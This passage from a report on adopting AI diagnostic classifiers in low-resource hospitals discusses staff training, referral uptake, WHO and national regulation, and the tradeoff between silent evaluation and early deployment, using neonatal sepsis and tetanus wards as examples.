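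Training has to continue as staff change. If nurses rotate every few months and are trained only once, before the launch, most of the staff on duty will soon be untrained. The silent evaluation should therefore include nights, weekends and at least one change of staff, and the ward's own nurses should attach the sensors instead of a research team.

Flagged patients must also be able to get care. Chevalier and colleagues use figures from 17% to 90% for the share of families who accept referral to hospital. If a village clinic's test flags 90% of infected babies and 17% of families accept, about 15% of infected babies reach hospital. Raising sensitivity to 95% adds less than one percentage point, while raising acceptance to 37% more than doubles the share who reach hospital. A hospital should count its available monitors, test cartridges and trained staff before it asks whether the classifier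 is sensitive enough.

### WHO guidance and national regulators

WHO's guidance on AI in health sets no numbers like those in the sepsis profile. Its 2021 ethics guidance gives principles such as accountability and protecting people's autonomy. Its *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) covers documentation, risk management, validation, data quality and privacy. Neither sets an acceptable miss rate. WHO's *Target product profile* for diagnostics in low- and middle-income settings is for makers of laboratory tests.

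National regulators generally treat such software as a medical device and require more evidence for higher-risk devices. India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017, which have covered software since 2020, sort devices into four classes, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Vietnam's Decree 98 of 2021 does the same, as do the regulators in South Africa and Kenya.

A classifier's regulatory class depends largely on what the maker says the product is for. A tetanus classifier sold as an aid to nurses may face lighter checks than one sold for deciding who leaves intensive care, even if a short-staffed ward would use both the same way. Registration doesn't show that a classifier works on a particular ward, so a hospital should still run its own silent evaluation.

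### How much proof is enough

People who agree on all these stages still disagree about how many of them a poor hospital must complete before it starts.

One side wants the same evidence required everywhere. Researchers at Adelaide University who reviewed silent trials would like them to be a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine, because many models fail in real hospitals. The argument is strongest where nobody is likely to catch a missed patient in time, as with tetanus on an understaffed ward. A lower standard for poor countries would also make their patients the test population for products that rich countries would not yet accept. And a temporary approval may become permanent if nobody pays for the trial that was supposed to follow.

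The other side compares the classifier with the care patients get now, which is often slow, and counts the people who die while researchers collect proof. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Target Point-of-Care Triage Test for Neonatal Sepsis* (Fedorov, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a test that just meets the WHO profile would save money and avert 206 DALYs per 1,000 infants assessed where they were born. This side can also point out that rich countries don't meet the strict standard themselves. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices authorised in the United States have support from prospective trials. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analysed 8,532 studies, found that most registered trials of medical AI are concentrated in a few places, so a hospital that waits for local trials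 could wait a long time.

The 206 DALYs depend heavily on assumptions about current care. Fedorov and colleagues assume that 6% of the infants get a blood culture, whereas Chevalier and colleagues assume about 60% for hospital-born babies. In the model, doctors also treat every high-risk infant whatever the test result, a safeguard that a real hospital would have to enforce. The Center for Global Development, which published the study, is proposing a $60 million fund for such a test.

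Current care may also be better than it looks. BIGG-REC, a database of health recommendations, lists a seven-sign clinical rule that WHO strongly recommends for finding serious infections in young infants. In one of the studies behind WHO's guidance, the presence of any one of 12 signs identified severe illness in the first week of life with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 74%. The study used a paediatrician's assessment as the reference standard instead of a blood culture, so these figures are not directly comparable with the WHO targets, but a new classifier would have to improve on a free rule that is already fairly good.

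The tetanus example shows which facts matter most. Suppose a ward admits 300 patients a year, half of whom are or will become severely ill, and has monitors for a fifth of all patients. An 18-month silent evaluation would delay use of the classifier for 450 patients, 90 of whom would get a monitor. The table shows how many more of the severe patients would have had a monitor during that time if the ward had used the classifier from the start.

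| How the ward chooses now | Classifier as accurate as reported | Classifier no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors as accurate as the Ghanaian trainees | 6 more | 25 fewer |
| Order of arrival | 31 more | No change |

Waiting to deploy a classifier does a lot of harm if the ward allocates monitors in order of arrival, but little if competent doctors choose who gets them. Starting early in the first kind of ward risks little beyond false reassurance, whereas a bad classifier does real damage in the second. People arguing for and against early deployment often overlook this difference. A ward can find out which situation it is in within a few weeks by recording who gets a monitor and who turns out to be severely ill.

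Twenty severe and 20 milder patients are usually enough to distinguish a classifier that is as accurate as reported from one that is no better than chance. The unit in Ho Chi Minh City admits that many in about two months. Showing that the classifier outperforms doctors would take several hundred monitored patients in each group.

The remaining disagreement is about patients who would lose care they now get. Where monitors are scarce, cleared patients mostly lose nothing, and someone who compares the tool with current care would accept a short silent evaluation followed by a staggered roll-out with audits. That seems right, provided cleared patients keep every check they get now. Using the classifier to move patients out of intensive care takes away monitoring they already have, so the case for deploying quickly is much weaker. People who want stronger evidence would then require a full silent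 evaluation showing that sensitivity is above the target, and a trial that rules out more than a small increase in harm, and a tetanus unit where 3% of patients die has no reason to accept less.
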